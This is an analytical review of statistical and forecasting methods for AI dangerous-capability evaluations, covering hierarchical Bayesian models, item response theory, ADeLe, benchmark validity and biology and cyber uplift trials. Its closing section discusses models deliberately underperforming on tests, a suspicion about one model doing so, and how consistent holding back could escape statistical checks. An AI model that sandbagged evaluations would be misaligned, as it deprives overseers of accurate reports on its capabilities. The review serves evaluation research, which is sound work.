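*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper released with software by five researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that evaluators with little data should do more than count passes. It says that conventional statistical tests need roughly 20 to 30 results per group, and that evaluators will often have fewer because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. A statistical model can make up for some of the missing data by using results from related tasks.

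Their method is a hierarchical Bayesian model. It is hierarchical because attempts belong to tasks, tasks to skills, and skills to broader domains, and Bayesian because it starts from a stated prior and updates it with the results. It estimates each skill partly from that skill's own results and partly from results on related skills, which statisticians call partial pooling.

In a simplified version, the estimate for one skill is

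w × (its own pass rate) + (1 − w) × (the average for all skills), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is how much success rates typically differ between skills, and σ²/n is the random variation in a pass rate from n tasks. Suppose a model averages 50% across several cyber skills but passes 4 of 5 tasks that involve exploiting a flaw. If skills typically differ by 10 percentage points, its estimated pass rate on exploitation tasks is about 55%, because five tasks are weak evidence. If the model had passed 40 of 50 such tasks, the estimate would be 70%.

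Partial pooling helps keep evaluators from overreacting to a lucky run, but it also lowers the estimate for an exceptional skill, which may be what a threat modeller is looking for. The estimate also depends on τ, which measures how much skills typically differ. If they differ by 30 points instead of 10, the estimate after 4 passes in 5 rises from 55% to 69%. An evaluator with only a few skills to compare has little data for estimating τ, so the result depends largely on the prior.

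Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that a Bayesian analyst has to state the prior, so others can criticise it. They also recommend checking what results the prior would predict before using it. That is a good answer for a research paper, but a developer deciding whether to release its own model has a commercial interest in a low estimate of the model's dangerous capabilities, so it would need to publish the prior before the test.

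Bayesian analysis is useful near a cut-off because it gives the probability that a model's true success rate is above it. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a threshold at 25% correct answers, where nobody would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous. If we treat all true rates as equally likely before a single test, a model that passes 6 of 20 tasks has a 74% chance of having a true rate above 25%. A model that passes 4 of 20 has a 37% chance, even though its score is 20%.

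These probabilities would help only if decision-makers used them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) raises the possibility that people would ignore uncertainty even with well-calibrated statistics, and leaves the question to future research.

Some of the advice in *HiBayES* doesn't suit very small tests. The paper treats two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A model that passes 12 of 20 tasks has an interval of about 39% to 78%, which contains the interval of 43% to 57% for a model that passes 100 of 200. An evaluator following this rule would call the two models equivalent, even though 20 tasks are too few to tell.

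The paper's first worked example also relies mostly on plentiful data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items would give a success rate of about 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning items as coding items. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two rates. Simply averaging them would have given a similar result, so the example is weak evidence for the method's value when data are scarce.

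### Which tools work at this scale

The table gives a rough judgement for each tool, based on the evidence above.

| Tool | What it needs | Use in dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson or Bayesian intervals | Independent tasks, even a few | Usable now |
| Hierarchical Bayesian models | Related tasks or models, and a defensible prior | Usable now, if evaluators fix the prior in advance |
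| IRT with one discrimination for all items | Tens of varied models | Probably usable for question sets |
| IRT with a separate discrimination for each item | A hundred models or more, and regularisation | Mostly out of reach |
| Adaptive testing | A large bank of calibrated items | Possible for knowledge questions, but not for long attacks |
| Check for inconsistent answers (sandbagging) | Many items of known difficulty | Possible only on large question sets |
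| Separate estimates of several abilities | Many models and items that isolate each skill | Mostly out of reach |

Scale AI's DualChem has 600 questions and about 30 models, which could be enough for a simple statistical model. If all 30 models had an ability matching a question's difficulty, the standard error of that difficulty would be about 0.24, and it would be larger for a mix of stronger and weaker models. That is precise enough to separate easy questions from hard ones, but 30 models are too few to estimate a separate discrimination for each question. Giving every question the same discrimination would be slightly wrong, but it could still predict new results better than using 600 very noisy estimates.

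Separating several abilities is even harder. Even with 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not clearly tell whether their safety benchmarks measure two abilities or three.

The shortages of tasks and models therefore explain some omissions much better than others. OpenAI's four sets of biology questions for the High threshold have between 60 and 322 questions each, which is plenty for a confidence interval and for a hierarchical model across the four sets. But OpenAI has a good reason not to estimate each question's discrimination, because it has too few models to do so unless it pools results with other organisations.

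In cybersecurity the shortage of tasks is much worse. GPT-6 Astra broke into two hardened targets picked by OpenAI's experts. Even if the experts had picked them at random and tried no others, the 95% interval for the model's success rate on such systems would run from 34% to 100%. A hierarchical model could add the failures on Irregular's targets to the estimate, but only if the two sets of targets were comparable.

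## How well can predictive methods forecast what a new model will do?

Predictive methods estimate how likely a model is to succeed at tasks it has not yet tried, such as attacks on hardened systems other than the two that GPT-6 Astra broke into. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes one such method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), and tests it on 15 language models.

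### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe starts by rating what each task demands. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for this, each covering one kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. The scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can solve an item at level 2, and one in a thousand can solve an item at level 4. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

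GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five authors also rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, which shows that it applies the rubrics as the authors do. This agreement doesn't show whether one person in a thousand can really solve a level-4 item, which the authors leave to future work.

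The 15 models then attempted all the items. To measure a model's ability on one scale, such as knowledge of natural science, the researchers kept only the items whose demand on that scale was at least as high as on any other. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had a natural science ability of 4.3, based on 3,785 items.

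Unlike IRT, ADeLe gets an item's difficulty from the task itself, so it needs thousands of results from the model being predicted but none from other models.

The paper's own example uses a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| | Quantitative reasoning | Logical reasoning | Inductive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
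| Demand of a typical GSM8K item | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The model's ability comfortably exceeds the demands on all three scales, so it should usually pass, and it scored 90.5%. Typical items in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, demand around 4 and on some scales 5, which leaves the model no margin, and it scored 13.3%. The profiles also explain why the model did slightly worse on the science test GPQA (59.1%) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8%). GPQA demands less reasoning, but it also demands scientific knowledge.

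Comparing profiles by eye predicts the direction of a result better than its size. Demands close to the model's abilities would suggest a pass rate nearer 50% than 13%. For numerical forecasts, Zhou and colleagues therefore train a separate predictor for each model, using a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. The predictor is trained on that model's earlier passes and failures, and it uses an item's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model will pass.

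### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested these predictors by hiding random items, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. Their main measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen item the model passed a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

| Hidden from the predictor | ADeLe | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
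|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The researchers compared ADeLe with two other prediction methods. One is a language model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to predict success from the text of the question. The other uses a numerical summary of the question's words. Both presumably learn which topics and phrasings go with failure, which helps little when the subject changes. ADeLe's ratings keep their meaning from one benchmark to the next, so its accuracy drops less.

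ADeLe's probabilities were also more accurate, differing from actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training and testing ADeLe's predictor for one model took about four seconds on an ordinary processor, while the Llama needed 300 hours on a GPU.

The averages hide weaker predictions for o1, the most accurate model in the study. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), the preprint of the Nature paper, lists the results for each model. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell only from 0.882 on random items to 0.826 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. On new benchmarks, ADeLe was therefore hardly better than the fine-tuned Llama (0.704) at telling o1's passes from its failures, though its probabilities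 were still much better calibrated. Current frontier models reason before they answer, as o1 does, so the o1 figure is more relevant to them.

The researchers attribute this to limits in their data. The 63 tasks miss many combinations of demands, and very few items are hard enough for the best models, which often succeed even at level 5. Any ability estimate above 5 is therefore an extrapolation. It also depends on an artificial point that the researchers added to every curve. This point sets success at level 20 to zero and carries half the weight in the fit.

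Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That number appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. Accuracy would also be a poor measure because o1 passed 84% of the items, so always predicting a pass would be 84% accurate but would miss every failure.

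PredictaBoard (2025) is a benchmark that scores a model and its predictor together, since a model that always fails is predictable but useless, and one that is usually right can still fail without warning. Zhou and colleagues describe it in their paper's supplement and suggest using it to compare ADeLe with other predictors. Their own figures give some idea of how often ADeLe's forecasts go wrong on individual items. Given one item that o1 passed and one that it failed, both from new benchmarks, ADeLe ranks the two in the wrong order 29% of the time. For GPT-4o, the rate is 17%.

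Staff judgement, the usual alternative to predictive methods, may be no better. The supplement cites a study by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance, and another in which human predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. Security experts may do much better on attacks in their own field, but developers would have to record and score the experts' predictions to find out.

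### Predicting a new model from a few answers

ADeLe can forecast how a model will do on a task that no model has attempted, but only if it already has thousands of results for that model. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) worked on the reverse problem of forecasting how a model with almost no results will do on tasks that many other models have attempted. They ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks and released the results as WILD, the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset.

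Their version of IRT gives each AI model one general ability, which matters for every item, and three narrower abilities, which matter more for some items than for others. The researchers fitted it to 55 of the models. They then used a few answers from each of the other ten to predict those models' average scores on tasks they had not yet attempted. They repeated this for 20 random divisions of the models.

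With 16 well-chosen items, the predictions for 112 tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. With 128 items, the error fell below 6 points. Some of this error is unavoidable because the researchers checked each prediction against 128 hidden items, and a score on that many items has a standard error of up to 4.4 points.

Token use matters as much as the number of items, because some items use 60 times as many tokens as others. Krumdick and colleagues chose the items that gave the most information per expected token. This cut the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the items expected to use the fewest tokens, regardless of information, did not work.

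A tester with four working days could use such a method to estimate a new model's scores on a hundred question sets, then spend the remaining time on the tests where the result is close. The method would be too imprecise to settle those close cases. With refusals counted as correct, Astra fell less than 9 points short of OpenAI's cut-off on ProtocolQA, and a forecast with an average error of 7 points could easily have put it on the wrong side.

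The experiment was also easier than forecasting the next frontier model. The models were divided at random, so most of the ten test models had both stronger and weaker models among the other 55. The strongest model would have been in the test group in about three of the 20 divisions, and would have counted for a tenth of the result in each. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the findings apply to them too.

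### Forecasting a larger model

A developer that wants safeguards ready before training ends needs a forecast for a model with no results at all. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combined IRT with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing that went into training it. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing, C:

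θ = a log(C) + b

The IRT formula then converts θ into a chance of passing each item. Suppose θ rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in computing, and an item has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 3. A model with θ = 0 passes 0.2% of the time. Three successive tenfold increases in computing raise the pass rate to 5%, then 50%, then 95%. Someone who knew the item's difficulty could have forecast this jump, which looks sudden in the pass rate even though ability rose steadily.

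Estimating that difficulty is hard because it normally requires models that sometimes answer the question correctly. Truong and colleagues' experiment did not have this problem. It used 6,612 saved versions of models trained on 25 different mixes of data, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They calibrated the questions on five of the mixes. For the other 20, they used results from smaller models to forecast which mix would do best at 1 billion parameters. Each forecast therefore went beyond the model sizes used to fit its trend. But they had separated the calibration models from the rest by data mix, not by size, so the difficulty estimates could already reflect results from models as large as the target.

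The method ranked the mixes more reliably than conventional scaling laws on four of the ten benchmarks and matched the best conventional version on three. On the other three it found no usable trend, which the paper attributes to questions that are nearly all equally difficult. Even the good results concern which of two small models would be better, whereas a threshold verdict depends on how good one very large model is.

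Truong and colleagues also measured ability on the easier half of each benchmark and used it to forecast results on the harder half, with small errors. Evaluators would similarly like to infer a model's performance on dangerous tasks from its performance on harmless ones. But the difficulty estimates for the harder questions again came from other models' attempts at them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the method to established benchmarks, and that difficulties measured under one test set-up may not hold under another.

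In a smaller experiment, the researchers used 50 attempts per question to forecast the chance of at least one success in up to 2,500 attempts. Their IRT method beat the plain method for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts has a 78% chance of failing all 50. The plain method would then predict that it never succeeds, although 2,500 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. IRT avoids a forecast of zero by using the model's results on other questions. This would be useful for judging what a patient attacker could achieve, but the researchers had removed the questions with extremely low success rates, where such a forecast matters most.

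They also propose a way to deal with the shortage of models. In simulations, IRT software needed only two models to recover question difficulties when it was given pass rates, instead of the 64 or more it needed with single passes and failures. The simulated pass rates were accurate to about one percentage point. Reaching that accuracy on a question that a model passes half the time takes about 2,500 attempts, which is feasible for short questions but not for attacks that last many hours.

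### How far the experiments are from a threshold verdict

| | ADeLe | WILD | Item response scaling laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models in the main results | o1 | Large models without explicit reasoning | 1 billion parameters, for the training forecasts |
| Tasks | Questions with one checkable answer | Mostly questions, mathematics and short coding tasks | Mostly multiple-choice questions |
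| Forecasts for a model stronger than any used for fitting | None, since each predictor needs the model's own results | Only by chance, in a few divisions | Yes for the trend in ability, but not for question difficulty |
| A dangerous capability as a main result | No | No | No |

The age of the models is a problem for ADeLe because a current frontier model would probably pass nearly all of its items, leaving the predictor too few failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues plan to add harder items and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which could solve this. Microsoft mentions GPT-5 among the models with improved reasoning but does not report how well ADeLe predicts GPT-5's results.

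Predicting performance on long agent tasks would require more than adding harder test items. The researchers excluded tasks with lengthy answers or several valid ones, because automatic graders handle them badly. A browser attack that takes 41 hours can succeed by many routes, and much of its difficulty lies in recovering from mistakes. One ADeLe scale rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, as METR's measure of difficulty does, but no ADeLe scale covers keeping a plan going over hundreds of steps.

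Hazardous items can also be harder to rate. The researchers dropped 0.9% of their items because GPT-4o gave no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged the item. Questions about growing pathogens would probably trigger such filters far more often. A developer could rate them with a helpful-only model, but most outside testers could not.

### Good averages and sudden jumps

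An average error can be small even when one forecast is badly wrong. If the predictions for 111 tasks were each off by 6.5 points and the prediction for the last one by 62.5, the average error over all 112 would still be 7 points. That would be excellent for a general ranking of models, but if the last task were exploiting browser flaws, a safety team relying on the forecast would badly misjudge a dangerous capability.

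Forecasts based on general ability work well when different skills improve together. But if a developer trains a model intensively to find software flaws, that skill may improve far more than the others. The forecast would then underestimate it, and evaluators could miss a dangerous capability.

Reasoning models are an example of uneven progress. Zhou and colleagues found that they were clearly better at logic, mathematics, and judging what other people believe or intend, while knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Someone extending the trend of earlier models would have had little reason to expect that pattern. Extrapolations of the time horizon or a capability index have the same weakness.

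ADeLe would not have forecast the change either, but it could have measured it as soon as the new models existed. Zhou and colleagues keep scales on which models don't yet differ, in case later ones do. Each predictor is also trained on the new model's own results, so its forecasts can stay accurate after a jump in ability if the rated tasks test the skill that improved. Forecasts for untried tasks are therefore more promising for judging a finished model than for planning safeguards a year ahead.

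### The case for safety work, and how to test it

Some uses that Zhou and colleagues propose need only modest accuracy. Red teams, who look for ways to make a model fail or misbehave, could concentrate on tasks whose demands the model handles worst. A monitoring system could pass a request to a human when the model is likely to get it wrong. Zhou and colleagues also suggest safety audits and new rubrics for a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

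Demand profiles could also show whether a model failed a dangerous-capability test because it lacked specialised knowledge, which an expert attacker could supply, or because it lost track of a long procedure.

The ratings can reveal problems with a test before any model takes it. Zhou and colleagues found that none of their 20 benchmarks both covered a wide range of demand for the abilities it claimed to measure and made only low demands on unrelated ones. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. A biology evaluator could run the same check on its own questions months before a new model arrives.

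Evaluators would need stronger evidence before relying on forecasts for a verdict. The most direct test would be to fit a predictor only on older models, freeze it, and forecast a stronger model's results on long tasks in cybersecurity or AI research. An ADeLe-style predictor could also use the new model's results on harmless tasks. The evaluator would then report the error for each domain, along with the largest and average errors. Staff should forecast the same results themselves, since the predictor only has to be better than the judgement it would supplement. Even accurate forecasts of scores would not show whether success on those tasks leads to real harm.

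OpenAI already has the results for a small test of this kind. On the 22 challenges based on its internal software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and Astra solved ten. Suppose a predictor built without Astra's results on those challenges gave Astra a 20% chance of solving each one. That implies about four successes, and if the challenges were independent, the chance of ten or more would be less than 1%. So 22 tasks are enough to expose a forecast that is much too low. A forecast for the next model, published before anyone runs the tests, would be more convincing because nobody could adjust the method to fit a known result.

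## Do these methods measure dangerous capability better than current tests do?

Even an exact forecast of scores on a biology test would help evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold only if models with higher scores also made it easier for someone to build a weapon. Statistical methods can't guarantee that. For example, a quiz on the Latin names of pathogens could fit an IRT model very well even if its scores had almost no connection with danger.

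Psychologists use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a test is valid. They check whether its tasks cover what the real activity requires (content evidence). They also check whether its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with those from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Finally, they compare scores with an outcome outside the test, as a university might compare entrance scores with later grades.

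Dangerous-capability tests are strongest on content, because threat modellers choose tasks to match the steps that hold an attacker back. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tasks in which a model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure and is scored from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means the instructions lack an essential component. AISI also verified selected protocols in a real laboratory, which supports treating a high score as a sign of workable instructions, though it doesn't show whether a novice could follow them.

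A test's content can also look right but miss part of the threat. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions for tests like the Virology Capabilities Test in technical language, but that people often read the scores as a guide to how much a novice would gain. A novice may not know what to ask a model, whereas an expert already knows which details matter and can often recognise a bad answer.

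### Tests that agree for the wrong reasons

Checking agreement between tests takes far more data. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen test four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 test seven aspects of safety, such as refusal, bias and privacy. The researchers gave the same label to benchmarks whose makers describe them in similar terms. They dropped four benchmarks that models had saturated and four whose scores depended too much on answer formatting, then compared how the other 48 rank the models.

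If the benchmarks' labels were accurate, two reasoning benchmarks would rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark would agree less with a knowledge benchmark. Capability benchmarks with the same label did rank the models similarly, but agreement was mostly no lower between benchmarks with different labels. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed as closely as two benchmarks with the same label.

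Many safety benchmarks didn't meet even the first expectation. Correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content). Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others with the same label.

Desai and colleagues then used IRT as a second check. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one model with a single ability for both and another with a separate ability for each, then used both models to predict results they had held back. Separate abilities raised the AUROC (the chance of ranking a passed item above a failed one) by 0.011 for reasoning paired with knowledge, and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks labelled as measuring the same aspect of safety. The paired safety benchmarks therefore had less in common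 than the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks did.

Benchmarks also agreed because of how they score answers. A shared format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did. When the researchers sorted benchmarks only by whether an AI judged the answers, a shared label no longer predicted agreement. Two biology tests with the same answer format could therefore agree without measuring the same skill. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and a hands-on task would be much better evidence that both measure the same skill.

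The researchers also examined benchmarks that they suspected were mislabeled. BBQ presents short social situations and asks questions that often can't be answered from the text. For example, it may describe a man and a woman who go to the gym and ask which of them is strong. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score, which is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A fairness test about predicting people's incomes, which the researchers also suspected was mislabeled, correlated more strongly with knowledge. OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusal, fitted its own label better than any capability label.

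None of the eleven labels is for dangerous capabilities, so the study can't show how often biology or cyber tests have the same problem. Desai and colleagues also warn that weak agreement may mean a concept has several parts, not that the tests are bad. A strong correlation with reasoning is less of a problem for a biology test than for a bias test, because a model that reasons better is probably more useful to an attacker. But a biology test with that correlation would still add little information to a general capability index, as Ai2's analysis of WMDP suggested.

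Evaluators need many models' results on many tests to run these checks. They can't tell from one model's pass rate on a bias test that the test is really measuring reasoning. The researchers released their results, so the maker of a new test could run some of the same models on it and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

### The same answers under different theories

An evaluator who reports a plain percentage may seem to have avoided statistical assumptions altogether. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that the percentage already contains a theory. It comes from classical test theory, in which

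observed score = true score + random error

and every question counts equally. In IRT, ability is instead the value that best explains which questions the model passed, so it depends on how hard and how discriminating those questions were.

A percentage score and an ability estimate can lead to different verdicts. Suppose two models each pass 60% of their questions, and every question has a discrimination of 1.5. If the first model's questions have a difficulty of 0, its estimated ability is about 0.27. If the second model's questions have a difficulty of 1, its estimated ability is about 1.27. Only the second model reaches an ability threshold of 1, although both have the same percentage score.

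Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight sets of questions. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability under item response theory (IRT) was lower on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier. IRT and average accuracy mostly ranked the models in the same order, but IRT separated some models that average accuracy could not, and it needed fewer questions.

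They also tried two theories that divide capability into separate skills. Under the first, only weak social reasoning could explain a model's poor results on movie recommendations. The second added world knowledge, which could explain many of the same failures, so it gave much higher estimates of the models' social reasoning from the same answers. An evaluator who estimates separate skills for a biological threat would also have to choose which skills to include, and that choice could move a model across a cut-off.

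All these theories treat a model's unexplained mistakes as random, but AI models also make systematic ones. A change in wording, settings or earlier conversation can shift the results. Most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question, often from the same small group of writers, so these shifts don't average out. Jo and Wilson used several wordings of each question to reduce the problem. Using several wordings would improve a percentage score as much as an IRT estimate.

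Their experiment doesn't show which theory better predicts anything outside the test, and they don't claim that any theory is best. They want evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean. For thresholds about novices, neither average accuracy nor the model's own ability is quite the right measure, because those thresholds concern what a person can do with the model. An evaluator could use IRT by treating the same person with and without AI as two test-takers. The difference between the two abilities would be the uplift.

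### From written questions to the laboratory

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether scores predict actual harm, which would be the most direct evidence of validity. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. If the risk were the same every year, such an outbreak would happen about once in 330 years. Evaluators therefore use the results of uplift trials as a substitute for data on actual harm.

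Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals and equipment but no protocols or technical instruction. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together imitate part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

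Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

Models of the same generation looked far more useful on written tests. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. Participants in the laboratory trial could use both models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based biology tasks with and without models from the same period.

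| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, novices' score | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |

Novices with AI scored higher than the experts on the virology test, but well below o3 on its own. The novices therefore failed to use some of the models' knowledge even on a written test. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all their tests, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The written tests had only ten human participants, who alternated between working with and without AI.

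Hong and colleagues suggest why so little of this advantage appeared in the laboratory. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not notice such errors. Participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video teaches manual skills better than text does.

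The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored, though behind at the last step of DNA assembly. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They therefore learned more from more sophisticated statistics than from the count of four against five, but only because they had a real outcome to analyse.

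Other evidence is mixed. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. It also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship on the cell task. AISI's summary gives no success rates for its internal studies, which makes them hard to compare with a controlled trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

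A trial in cybersecurity had a similar result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) studied 157 people attempting three complete attacks on practice systems. The uplift in completed attacks was mostly not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first steps, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without it. The models refused some requests from half of the participants with AI, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards. The trial has little bearing on OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns what a model can do without human help.

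### How much one trial can prove

Hong and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a model can outscore virologists on written tests without greatly improving a novice's chances in the laboratory. It can't show whether models with higher written scores give more help. That would require separate results for several models of different ability, and this trial pooled all its models in one group.

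Testing four models separately, with a control group, would take at least 375 people. That figure assumes about 75 people per group, which the researchers planned using success rates that turned out to be far too optimistic. In a METR post (2026), one of the trial's organisers proposes a series of trials, perhaps two a year, to validate the quicker tests that developers run on each model. The organiser compares the 2025 trial's cost of $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology benchmarks, but considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

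The trial also provides little evidence about current models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that later models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test, and novices may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They did not study experts or the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

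Even a perfect trial would be only a substitute for the harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine that a repeat trial found five times as many successes with AI as without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters considered the trial relevant but expected risk to rise much less than laboratory success. This relationship between laboratory success and risk is also a judgement, because nobody has outbreak data to check it against.

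### What the experts had expected

The trial was also a rare check on expert judgement. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
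| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were the least accurate. The differences between groups are uncertain because each group had so few people, and this was only one trial.

The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices in general. Both groups overestimated what AI would add by similar amounts, with the virologists predicting 10 percentage points and the superforecasters 8. Neither group's forecasts were therefore clearly better on the point that matters most for judging uplift. The results are still a reason not to treat specialist knowledge as proof of good judgement about uplift.

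### Models that hold back

Every test described so far assumes that a model tries to succeed, even when it recognises that it is being tested. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but that it had found no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. Mowshowitz's suspicion about GPT-6.2 Astra shows that this possibility had become harder to dismiss a year later.

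Standard IRT is vulnerable because it assumes that the chance of success rises with ability, so it treats deliberate failures as inability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add a model's tendencies to the analysis. For a tendency θ, such as caution, they multiply two curves:

P(pass) = A × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))

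Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the tendency helps, a sets how steeply success falls off outside that range, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500, although both might be able to calculate the averages.

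The researchers used prompts to push six families of models towards or away from tendencies such as risk aversion. Predictions of the models' results were more accurate when they used both tendencies and abilities than when they used either alone. The researchers did not study deliberate underperformance, which may be harder to capture because a model could underperform only on questions it recognises as dangerous. An evaluator would need items that provoke this tendency to different degrees, and could not easily know in advance which items do.

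Current tests are no less vulnerable than psychometric and predictive methods to a model that deliberately underperforms. Such a model can lower its pass rate by failing tasks, and can distort expert red-teaming and uplift trials by giving experts and novices poor advice. Psychometric methods have a modest advantage because they include statistical checks for inconsistent answers. A forecast based on harmless tasks could also show that a model's score on dangerous ones is suspiciously low. Neither the checks nor the forecast would prove that the model underperformed on purpose, and both could fail to detect a model that held back consistently on everything.

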